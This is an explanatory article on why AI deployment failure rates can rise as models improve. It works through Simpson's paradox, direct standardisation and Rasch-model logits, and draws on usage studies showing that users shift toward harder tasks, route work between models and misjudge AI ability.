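# Why deployment failure rates mislead when users give better AI models harder tasks

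## What a deployment failure rate measures

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep logs of what users asked a model and what it did. Analysts can use these logs to calculate a deployment failure rate, the share of tasks in real use on which the model does not do what the user wanted. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because the rate also depends on which tasks users choose, and their choices change as they learn what a model can do. If users give a new model harder tasks, it can fail on a larger share of them than the old model did on its tasks, even if it is better at every kind of task.

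### An average over the task mix

Suppose an analyst sorts the tasks in a log into groups, numbered 1 to K, from easiest to hardest. Let f stand for the chance that the model fails on a task in a given group, and w for the share of all tasks that fall in that group. The shares add up to one, and together they make up the task mix. The deployment failure rate is then a weighted average:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

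The f terms describe how the model does on each kind of task. The w terms describe what people ask of it, and they can change even when the model stays the same.

The w terms can make a large difference in real logs. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published success rates for about a million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, from one week in November 2025. Overall, 67% of conversations succeeded, compared with 61% for requests about software development and 78% for requests about managing everyday personal life. If everything short of success counts as failure, a log of only software requests would have a failure rate of 39%, and a log of only personal requests would have a rate of 22%, even though much the same models handled both.

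The mix of tasks changes fairly quickly. Anthropic (2026) reported in the next edition of the same series that, by February 2026, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Tasks became slightly simpler, partly because more casual users had signed up and partly because many students were on holiday. Such a change could lower the failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

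The rate also depends on who judges whether a task failed and how success is defined. In the January figures, a Claude model judged this by reading each transcript. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the programming tool Claude Code, uses both a loose and a strict definition of success. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations had at least partial success 89% of the time and "verified success", which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time. The failure rate for those sessions is therefore 11% or 66%, depending on the definition.

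Researchers can also ask users whether a conversation failed. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failure in 30.0% of conversations that included a follow-up prompt and 12.0% of those that did not. Since 61.5% of conversations had a follow-up, the overall reported failure rate was about 23%. Some of those failures would look like successes in the transcript because the user noticed a fault and worked around it without saying so. Comparing two models requires using the same definition of failure for both, and the example that follows assumes this.

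### A better model with a higher failure rate

Take two models, each with 1,000 logged tasks. The numbers are invented.

| | Easy tasks that fail | Hard tasks that fail | All tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45 of 900 (5%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) |
| New model | 8 of 400 (2%) | 150 of 600 (25%) | 158 of 1,000 (15.8%) |

The new model fails less than half as often as the old one on easy tasks and half as often on hard tasks. Its overall failure rate is still 6.3 percentage points higher, because hard tasks make up 60% of its work and only 10% of the old model's.

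Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every group of a population vanishes or reverses in the population as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) includes an example from an early comparison of Covid-19 deaths. A larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China.

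A model's overall failure rate is a weighted average of its rates on easy and hard tasks, so it must lie between the two. That range is 5% to 50% for the old model and 2% to 25% for the new one. Because the ranges overlap, the new model can have the higher overall rate. If the old model's mix doesn't change, its rate stays at 9.5%, and the new model's rate passes that once hard tasks make up about a third of the new model's work. If the new model failed on only 4% of hard tasks, its overall rate would be lower than the old model's under any mix.

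Reversals are rare in randomly generated data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which they occurred no more than about 3% of the time. That low rate is little reassurance about usage logs, because users choose tasks with the model in mind, so a better model may well come with a harder mix of tasks.

### Standardisation

The usual remedy goes back to a dispute about death rates. In December 1843 Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London using the average age at death to compare the health of different districts. Neison, an actuary, answered the following month that no two districts have the same distribution of ages. He recalculated the figures as if each district had the age distribution of the capital. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) begins its history of the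 method with Neison's paper. Statisticians now call the method direct standardisation. It keeps each population's own rate within every group but weights the groups by their shares in one stated population.

For AI models, this gives a standardised failure rate, the rate a model would have on a stated, fixed task mix. On the old model's mix, the new model would fail on 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25% = 4.3% of tasks, against the old model's 9.5%. On the new model's mix, the old model would fail on 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%, against the new model's 15.8%. The new model roughly halves the failures on both mixes, but the improvement is 5.2 percentage points on the old model's mix and 16.2 on the new model's, so a standardised rate means little without the task mix used to calculate it.

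Anthropic's February data includes a similar comparison, but between groups of users rather than models. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Comparing the two groups within the same narrowly defined tasks reduced the gap to about 3 points, so some of the raw difference came from the tasks each group chose.

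Standardisation works only if the tasks within a group are comparable, whichever model received them, so the groups must be narrow enough. Keiding and Clayton retell a case from the 1880s in which they were too broad. The Danish statistician Westergaard counted 341 deaths among Denmark's doctors between 1815 and 1870. National death rates, adjusted for age, predicted 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors were concentrated in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the prediction rose to 392, and doctors looked rather healthy. He advised dividing the data further until the result stops changing.

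The same thing can happen inside the "hard" group of the two-model example. Suppose it contains both hard and very hard tasks:

- The old model received 90 hard tasks and failed on 45% of them. It also received 10 very hard ones and failed on 95%.
- The new model received 300 of each, and failed on 10% of the hard tasks and 40% of the very hard ones.

These figures add up to the original totals of 50 failures in 100 for the old model and 150 in 600 for the new. But the new model's standardised failure rate on the old mix of tasks is now 3.1%, compared with 4.3% under the coarser grouping. The two-group calculation understated the improvement because it corrected for only part of the change in tasks.

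Sorting tasks into finer groups doesn't help if the groups don't track difficulty. Anthropic (2026), in a summary of its January findings, grouped tasks by the years of schooling a person would need to understand the prompt. Claude succeeded on 66% of college-level tasks and 70% of those below high-school level. If every task in a log moved from the lower level to the higher, the failure rate would rise by only four points, so standardising on schooling would correct for very little. Difficulty may matter that little on Claude.ai, or schooling may be a poor proxy for it. Anthropic also notes that users bring tasks they are more confident will work, which could narrow the difference between levels.

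### Ability, difficulty and the logit

Two or three groups are a crude way to describe difficulty. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, puts every task on a continuous scale and puts the test-takers on the same scale. A model's position is its ability, and a task's position is its difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the distance between them:

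P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. If a model succeeds three times for every failure, the odds are 3 and the logit is ln 3, or about 1.1. Under the Rasch model, this logit is simply ability minus difficulty. Some values, which a reader can check with a calculator:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
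|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2.9 | 95% | 5% |
| 3.9 | 98% | 2% |

The two-model example fits this curve quite well. If the old model has an ability of 0, and the hard and easy tasks have difficulties of 0 and −2.9, the old model fails on half the hard tasks and about 5% of the easy ones. A new model with an ability of 1 fails on 27% of the hard tasks and 2% of the easy ones, close to the 25% and 2% in the example. The same one-logit gain lowers the failure rate by 23 points on hard tasks but only 3 points on easy tasks. This is why a difference between two percentages is a poor measure of progress when the tasks differ, and why the logit scale is useful.

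Researchers already use these tools on language models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) prefer ability estimates to plain accuracy because ability estimates take account of which questions a model got right, not just how many. Their version of IRT gives each question a discrimination as well as a difficulty. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

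The Rasch model assumes that the better of two models is better on every task, by the same number of logits. Real models do not always fit this assumption. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on marking pupils' answers to science questions, and divided the answers into five bands by how hard they were to mark. Accuracy fell from each band to the next, partly because the difficulty estimates came from the same markings, but models with similar overall scores declined at quite different rates. For such models, a single ability number is only a summary, and which model does better can depend on how hard the tasks are. Estimating ability from logs in which every model faced different tasks brings further problems.

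### Two questions for one number

Whether an analyst should adjust for the task mix depends on what the analyst wants to know. A standard medical example in favour of adjusting is a set of kidney stone data in which treatment A succeeded in 78% of patients and treatment B in 83%, although A did better on both small and large stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights both treatments to the same mix of stones, and A comes out ahead. The correlations in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* explain the reversal. Stone size has a correlation of 0.52 with the choice of treatment and 0.20 with the outcome, while the correlation between treatment and outcome is only 0.06. Each patient's stone size was set before anyone chose a treatment, so a fair comparison has to hold size constant.

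Task difficulty is different because the release of a better model can itself change what people ask for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a confounder, which influences both the cause and the effect, from a mediator, which lies on the path between them. In its example, contraceptive pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, a mediator that causes clots too. Someone who wants the pill's net effect on clots should not hold pregnancy constant, and someone who wants the net effect of a model release on the number of failures should likewise not hold the task mix constant. Pearl, a theorist of causal inference, proved that if an action makes an event more likely in every group and does not change the groups' relative sizes, it must make the event more likely overall. The release of a better model may not meet that condition,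 because it can change the relative sizes of the groups of tasks.

To measure what the model can do, an analyst has to hold the tasks fixed. In the example, the new model fails on 4.3% of the old mix of tasks, against 9.5% for the old model, a gain of about one logit in ability. The raw failure rate measures how often the model's present use goes wrong, and it has risen from 9.5% to 15.8%. A company that pays staff to find and repair the failures must budget for 158 per thousand tasks, whatever the reason for the increase. The failure rate alone doesn't show how much harm each failure does, or that the company now gets 450 hard tasks done per thousand tasks, where it used to get 50.

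## Evidence that users bring harder tasks to better models

Difficulty adaptation means that users shift to harder tasks as the model they use gets better. AI companies have published a good deal of usage data since late 2025, and most of it suggests that this happens. But the tasks in a log can get harder even if no user has taken on harder work. Users with several models to choose from may send their hardest tasks to the strongest one, and new users may bring different tasks from existing users. An analyst who wants to predict the next model's failure rate needs to know which of these causes was at work, because they don't all move the failure rate in the same direction.

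### Longer and more complex requests

Some of the clearest figures come from developers who use Cursor, an AI coding tool. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* summarises research that the company behind Cursor did with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. They studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period in which Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Average weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Low-complexity messages increased by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%.

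Developers first used the better models to do more work of the same complexity, and began to take on more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study. The researchers suggest that developers need time to learn what a better model can do, and firms need time to reorganise their work around it. If so, a failure rate from the first month after a release reflects roughly the old task mix, while a rate from the third month may reflect a harder one.

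The shift toward complex messages was moderate. The ratio of complex to simple messages rose by 38% (1.68 / 1.22 = 1.38). If every message counted as either simple or complex, and the 44% growth covers the same messages, complex ones went from about 48% of the total to about 56%. For a model that fails on 2% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, like the new model in the invented example, that change in mix alone would raise the failure rate by about 1.8 percentage points.

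Melas-Kyriazi doesn't say how the researchers rated complexity or whether they followed the same developers throughout, and mentions no comparison group that kept the older models. These gaps make the lag hard to measure. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, around when the late growth in complex messages began, so some of that growth may be a quick response to Opus 4.6 rather than a slow response to Opus 4.5.

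Part of the shift to harder tasks may come from better models creating harder work when they do the easier work, rather than from users becoming more ambitious. Messages about documentation grew by 62%, architecture by 52% and code review by 51%, but messages about the styling of user interfaces grew by only 15%. Melas-Kyriazi points out that when AI writes more code, developers have more code to document, understand and review.

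*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty more concretely, as the time an experienced person would need to do the task without AI. It studies use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. A small language model estimated the time from the text of each request, using a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to need an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who sent at least one estimated to need eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

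These are shares of users, not of requests, and a user needs only one long request in a month to count. The share therefore rises when people simply send more requests, even if the requests are no harder. Suppose each request has a chance p of needing an hour or more of human work, and a user sends n requests a month. The chance that at least one of them is that long is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 4.3%, this comes to about 36% for ten requests a month, close to December's figure, and about 71% for 28 requests a month, close to May's. So the one-hour share could double if users sent nearly three times as many requests, without any change in what they asked for.

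The eight-hour figure is harder to explain this way. Sending twice as many requests can at most double the chance of including a very long one. If the kinds of requests had not changed, a rise from 2.1% to 25.6% would take at least twelve times as many requests per user. For comparison, messages per user on Cursor rose by 44% in eight months. So very long tasks probably made up a larger share of Codex requests in May than in December. How much larger is unclear, and the failure rate depends on that share, not on how many users ever sent such a request.

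The users changed as well. Codex had more than five times as many weekly active users on June 1, 2026 as on January 1, so fewer than a fifth of the June users can have been active at the start of the year. If individual accounts grew at a similar pace, the December and May figures describe mostly different people. Newcomers could have lowered the figures if they were casual users with small requests, or raised them if they asked for a whole app in their first message. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work.

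For Claude Code, Anthropic used price instead of time. A model estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the researchers calibrated the estimates against real job postings. Across about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, the average estimated value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It rose by 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing it. Because the value rose within each of these kinds of work, a shift from cheap kinds to expensive ones cannot fully explain the overall increase. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose over these months, so more valuable tasks did not bring a higher failure rate here.

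Price is a rough guide to difficulty. A long but routine job can cost more than a short and difficult one, and Anthropic uses the estimates mainly to compare tasks over time. The estimates may also rise because the model improved, since Claude may complete more work in a session even if the user asks for the same thing. The sample has only about 1.7 sessions per person over seven months, too few to show whether individual users became more ambitious. Management, sales and law grew fastest among occupations outside software, and their work may cost more without being harder.

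In the same data, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, which makes the task mix harder to interpret. Anthropic had seen a smaller shift on Claude.ai between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025, when debugging tasks fell from 16.1% to 13.3% of conversations and tasks that create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%. The company tentatively suggested that more reliable models leave users with less to fix. If so, some of the missing requests may have been repairs of a model's earlier mistakes, and a better model would lead to fewer of these even if its users attempted nothing new.

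### Routing between models

Companies usually sell several models at once. Anthropic's classes are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Opus is the most capable. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that 51% of conversations on paid Claude.ai accounts in February used Opus. The share was 55% for computing and mathematical tasks and 45% for educational tasks.

The differences between individual occupations are larger. On Claude.ai, 34% of tasks that belong to software developers used Opus, compared with 12% of tasks that belong to tutors. These shares are lower than those for paid accounts, presumably because they include free accounts. If so, some of the gap between the two occupations may reflect who pays for a subscription rather than how people match models to tasks.

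Anthropic also compared the choice of model with the hourly wage of the workers who normally do each task. For every extra $10 of wage, the Opus share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points on the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. API customers may have more reason to switch between models, since they pay more per token for Opus. Wages, like freelance prices, are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a tutor's question about a proof can be harder than a higher-paid developer's request to rename a variable.

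Users' choice of model varies more by product than by task. In its June 2026 report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. If the two groups were equal in size, Claude Code would account for 84% of Opus's sessions and about 34% of the other models' sessions. Comparing their raw failure rates would then mostly mean comparing programming with chat. Default settings, usage limits and users' own judgement may all contribute to the difference in Opus's share between products.

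Routing can change both models' failure rates even if users' requests stay the same. Suppose users have 700 easy and 300 hard requests a month. When a new model arrives, they send it all the hard requests and 200 of the easy ones, and leave the rest with the old model. As in the invented example, the old model fails on 5% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while the new model fails on 2% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones.

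| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before the release | 700 | 300 | 185 | 18.5% |
| Old model, after the release | 500 | 0 | 25 | 5% |
| New model, after the release | 200 | 300 | 79 | 15.8% |

After the release, the new model fails about three times as often as the old one. The old model's failure rate has dropped from 18.5% to 5%, although nobody has changed the model. Users now have 104 failures a month, down from 185. An analyst who tracked the old model's failure rate over time would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

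### New users and easier tasks

Claude.ai tasks became slightly easier over the winter of 2025–26, even as Anthropic released better models. Between November and February, the average hourly wage attached to a task fell from $49.30 to $47.90, according to Anthropic. The schooling a person would need to understand the user's side of the conversation fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. However, people without AI would have been slightly less able to do the February tasks, which points to harder tasks. All these changes are small, and with a million conversations in the sample, even a tiny change is statistically significant.

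The drop came partly from casual users asking about sports results or the weather, and partly from programmers moving to other products. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API, which carries much of the traffic from Claude Code. Some of the demanding work had moved to a different log, so someone who studied only the Claude.ai log might mistake this shift for users becoming less ambitious.

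Anthropic also compared users by how long ago they had signed up. With each additional year since sign-up, users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Longer-term users tended to ask for help with AI research, manuscripts and start-up fundraising, while newer users asked for haikus and help with party food.

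Anthropic compared different people at one moment, not the same people over time, so these figures don't prove that people become more ambitious with practice. Programmers were more likely to sign up early, and people who got little out of Claude may have left before Anthropic drew its sample. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that a wave of new sign-ups will tend to make the average task easier.

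Even so, newcomers probably explain only part of the winter's change. Among people who had signed up a year earlier, the personal share was 38%, above November's overall average of 35%. The personal share would have risen among established users too, because programming work moved elsewhere and students were on holiday.

The task mix also changes with the day of the week and with new product features. In the spring of 2026, when Anthropic began sampling conversations continuously, it found that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That is about twice the seven-point rise between November and February. Searches of electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of Claude.ai conversations in 2025, which Anthropic attributes largely to the launch of web search. Two samples from different weeks, or from either side of a product launch, can therefore differ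 for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the model.

After a better model arrives, the share of hard tasks in a log can stay the same even if established users bring more of them, because newcomers may bring mostly easier tasks. Suppose 30% of requests are hard before the new model arrives. Afterward, 50% of established users' requests are hard, but newcomers send just as many requests, and only 10% of those are hard. The overall share is still 30%.

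### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can rule out new users as the reason tasks get harder by studying the same people throughout. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same people used two products from the AI search company Perplexity. Search answers questions, while Computer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. Users' requests to Computer required more demanding thinking and broader expertise than their requests to Search, and tended to bundle several connected steps together.

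Yang and colleagues also compared pairs of Computer and Search sessions that began with almost identical queries. They estimate that Computer cut the time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36. Dissatisfaction per query was 55% lower on Computer than on Search. Users therefore had good reason to prefer Computer for demanding work, and they brought it harder tasks.

It is unclear whether these users became more ambitious or only moved existing work to Computer. Yang and colleagues found that some activities on Computer were almost absent from the same users' searches, so users were not just moving their harder Search tasks to Computer. But they may previously have done that work by hand or with another company's product, which Perplexity's logs would not show. Search and Computer are also different kinds of product, so the results may not apply to a new version of the same model.

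Studying a single organisation also limits the effect of newcomers. In a study of its own staff, reposted by OwnYourAI, Anthropic analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025 and found that average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8. New hobbyists can't explain that increase, but new employees might, or staff who moved harder work to Claude Code from other tools. People who work at an AI company also have unusual access to new models and unusual reasons to test their limits.

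Anthropic's newer research on its workforce has a better design for this purpose because it followed the same employees over time, but it measured their output rather than the difficulty of their tasks. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. However, employees can produce more without doing anything harder, which is roughly what Cursor's developers did in the first weeks after a better model arrived.

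There is less experimental evidence, and it is less favourable to difficulty adaptation. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Dillon and others gave workers a generative AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that they took on more tasks or different ones. Unlike the usage logs, an experiment can separate the effect of the tool from the habits of people who choose to use it. But this one tested access to a tool rather than an upgrade to a better model, and help with email may not make much new work possible.

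Of these studies, only the one by Yang and colleagues compares the difficulty of the tasks that the same people bring to a weaker and a stronger system. It can rule out newcomers as an explanation, but it can't fully separate ambition from routing. To do that, researchers would have to choose a group of users before a model's release, record their requests to every model they use before and after it, and rate all the requests on the same scale of difficulty. If the group's requests as a whole became harder, its members had become more ambitious, or had at least handed over work they used to do themselves. Differences in difficulty between the models within the group would measure routing, and comparing the group with the full log would measure the effect of new users. Giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of the group first would help to separate its effect from those of the season,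 new features and practice.

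## Why the failure rate can stay flat while ability rises

When users bring harder tasks to a better model, the effect on the failure rate depends on how much harder the tasks are. The rate falls if they are only slightly harder and rises if they are much harder. In one simple case, the added difficulty exactly cancels the gain in ability and the rate stays flat, even though the user isn't aiming for any particular failure rate.

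### A user who chooses the difficulty

This case is an illustration, not a description of real users. A user can pick a task of any difficulty b for a model of ability a, and the chance of success, P, follows the Rasch curve. A finished task is worth exp(k b), with k between 0 and 1, and a failed task is worth nothing. Harder tasks are worth more, and k sets how much more. At k = 0.3, a task one logit harder is worth exp(0.3) = 1.35 times as much. The user wants the highest expected value:

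V = exp(k b) × P

The best difficulty takes three steps to find:

1. Take the logarithm, which peaks at the same b as V does: ln V = k b + ln P.
2. Find the slope with respect to b. The first term contributes k. On the Rasch curve, the slope of ln P is −(1 − P), which is minus the chance of failure.
3. Set the total slope to zero: k − (1 − P) = 0, so 1 − P = k.

The chance of failure keeps rising with b, so the slope crosses zero only once, and the difficulty at that point is the single best choice. The failure rate there is exactly k, whatever the ability a. The chosen difficulty rises with ability, since b = a − ln((1 − k) / k). For k = 0.3, the last term is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

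| Ability | Chosen difficulty | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 70% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 70% | 0.99 |

Suppose making a task 0.01 logits harder raises its value by 0.3%. It also lowers the model's chance of success, by a relative 0.1% if the failure rate is 10% and by 0.5% if it is 50%. Harder tasks therefore have a higher expected value until the failure rate reaches 30%. A better model reaches that rate at a higher difficulty, so the failure rate can stay at 30% as ability rises.

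With the better model and harder tasks, the expected value of each attempt rises by 82%. If the user had kept the old tasks, the failure rate would have dropped to 5.5%, but the expected value would have been only 0.73. An analyst who looked only at the failure rate would see 30% both times and might conclude that the model had not improved.

### What breaks the result

Users may run out of harder tasks, and the failure rate then falls as ability rises. For example, if the hardest task a user has is one with a difficulty of 0.5, a model of ability 2 fails on 18% of such tasks and a model of ability 4 fails on 3%.

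Failures may also have a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to read a useless answer. If each failure costs c whatever the task was worth, the same steps give

failure rate = k / (1 + c exp(−k b))

The failure rate is now below k, and it rises toward k as the tasks become more valuable, because the fixed cost is smaller relative to the reward. With k = 0.3 and c = 1, the user's best choices give failure rates of about 10%, 16% and 21% for abilities of 0, 2 and 4. The failure rate rises because the model improves, even though the user chooses the best task each time.

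If the loss from a failure grows in proportion to the task's value, the failure rate is again the same at every ability level. The expected value becomes exp(k b) × (P − d(1 − P)), where d is the loss as a share of the task's value. The bracketed part depends only on the gap between a and b, so the best gap is the same for every model. The loss only lowers the constant failure rate. If a failure loses as much as a success gains (d = 1), the user with k = 0.3 accepts a failure rate of 13% instead of 30%.

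When k is 1 or more, the slope k − (1 − P) is always positive, so harder tasks always have higher expected value and there is no best difficulty. A user in this situation would pick the hardest task available and fail almost every time. People who give a model famous unsolved problems may be in roughly this situation, since one success would make up for many failures.

Users presumably differ in k, so each would have their own constant failure rate. The overall rate would change only if the mix of users changed, for example after many new users signed up.

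### Partial adaptation

Real users may adapt less than fully, or more. Let f now stand for the fraction of an ability gain that users match with harder tasks. If ability rises by g logits, difficulty rises by f × g, and

change in the logit of success = (1 − f) × g

Starting from 70% success, a gain of 2 logits has these effects:

| Fraction f | Rise in difficulty | Chance of success | Failure rate |
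|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 59% | 41% |

If users' tasks vary in difficulty, the formula applies to each task, and the analyst has to average the resulting percentages.

The fraction f probably changes over time. If most users take weeks to move to harder work, as Cursor's developers did, f starts near 0 and grows, so the failure rate drops just after a release and then climbs back.

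The formula also shows why we can't infer the gain in ability from a failure rate without information about the tasks. Suppose the rate falls from 30% to 25%, so the logit of success rises by about 0.25. A gain of 0.25 logits with no adaptation would produce that rise, and so would a gain of 2 logits with f at 0.87.

### Less checking

Users can also respond to a better model by checking its work less, even if their tasks stay the same. Qi and Wang (2026) model this choice mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker with a fixed number of hours wants to complete as many projects as possible. The worker sets up each project, an AI attempts it, and the worker then spends some time reviewing and correcting the result. Longer reviews fix a larger share of the AI's failures but leave time for fewer projects.

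At the worker's best choice, their equations imply that the share of projects that still fail after review is

failure rate = 1 / (review time + set-up time + 1)

A better AI makes it worthwhile to review less, so review rescues a smaller share of the AI's failures. If setting up a project takes one unit of time and one unit of review rescues 63% of the AI's failures, then 32% of projects fail without any help from the AI. With an AI that succeeds alone half the time, the worker stops reviewing and 50% fail, but the worker completes more projects, 0.50 per unit of time instead of 0.32. The failure rate falls only when the AI improves beyond this point.

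That calculation assumes that the worker knows how good the AI is. Qi and Wang's main result is that a better AI can reduce the number of completed projects if workers overestimate it. Suppose the worker in the same example believes the AI succeeds alone on 33% of projects, when it actually succeeds on 18%. The worker completes 0.34 projects per unit of time. A better AI succeeds on 29%, but the worker believes it succeeds on 50% and stops reviewing its work. Output falls to 0.29, less than the worker completed without AI, and 71% of projects fail. Workers who underestimate the AI still benefit from each improvement, but more slowly.

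### Acting on a wrong belief

Wrong beliefs distort the choice of task as well. In the first illustration, a user with k = 0.3 picks a task 0.85 logits below what they believe the model's ability to be. The failure rate then depends on k and on the error in that belief:

| Believed ability | Failure rate | Expected value lost |
|---|---|---|
| One logit too low | 14% | 9% |
| Correct | 30% | none |
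| One logit too high | 54% | 11% |

Users who overestimate the model choose tasks that are too hard, which raises the failure rate. If they underestimate it, they choose tasks that are too easy, and the failure rate is lower than it would be if they used the model well. An error of one logit in either direction reduces the value they get by only about a tenth, so they have little reason to correct it. Two groups with failure rates of 14% and 54% could get almost the same benefit from the same model.

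Users' beliefs also explain the fraction f. If users know the old model's ability and always choose tasks 0.85 logits below the ability they believe a model has, then f is the gain they believe the new model has made, divided by its actual gain. It is 0 if they haven't noticed the improvement and 1.25 if they overestimate it by a quarter.

Users who underestimate an AI can also keep work out of the usage log. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) compares workers who think an AI succeeds 60% or 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. The pessimists do more of the work by hand. This protects them from some bad delegation, but they also go without the AI's help on tasks where it would have been useful, and the log contains neither kind of task.

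People seem to revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Estimates also partly carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy differed between them. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than others' began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. The AI never improved during a task, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an upgrade, but slow learning of this kind would make users underestimate a better model for a while after its release.

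Users who underestimate a model may take longer to correct their view than users who overestimate it. Qi and Wang point out that people usually learn whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice. Users who overestimate a model soon see it fail, but those who never give it hard tasks see nothing that would change their minds.

Even an accurate average may mislead. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, where long spans are dangerous. If half the spans are 2 metres and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. In the same way, users' tasks fall into the large gaps in a model's knowledge more often than a simple average over the gaps suggests. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span,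 but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. A user who can tell which tasks fall on short spans does better by using the model only for those, which would lower the failure rate without any change to the model.

### How people judge what an AI can do

The illustrations so far treat the user's mistake as a single number. Experiments suggest that people also misjudge which tasks are hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people estimate an AI's ability from its successes and failures, much as item response theory does, but partly substitute human difficulty for the AI's own:

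perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly people project human difficulty onto the AI.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and did about equally well on problems that people find easy and hard. The 911 participants expected it to get around 90% right on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Users with these beliefs would overshoot on work that looks easy and undershoot on work that looks hard. As problems got harder for people, predictions about ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as another group's predictions about people. That doesn't mean λ is one half, because predictions from the most optimistic tenth of that other group had almost the same slope as those about ChatGPT.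 Part of the difference may reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics.

Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their prediction for another. Their expectations rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. This way of updating makes sense for judging a person, but it was misleading for this version of ChatGPT because its results were almost unrelated to how hard people find the problems.

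Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether practice corrects the error. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 55% of participants chose this policy at the end and 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem. When it was called a black box, 73% chose the best policy and 15% chose the AI for both.

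The last comparison is less secure, because it comes from a second sample of 117 people. In a larger first sample, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but it did not make the best policy more common. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems by school level in the second sample because they think many participants in the first hadn't realised which problems were harder for people.

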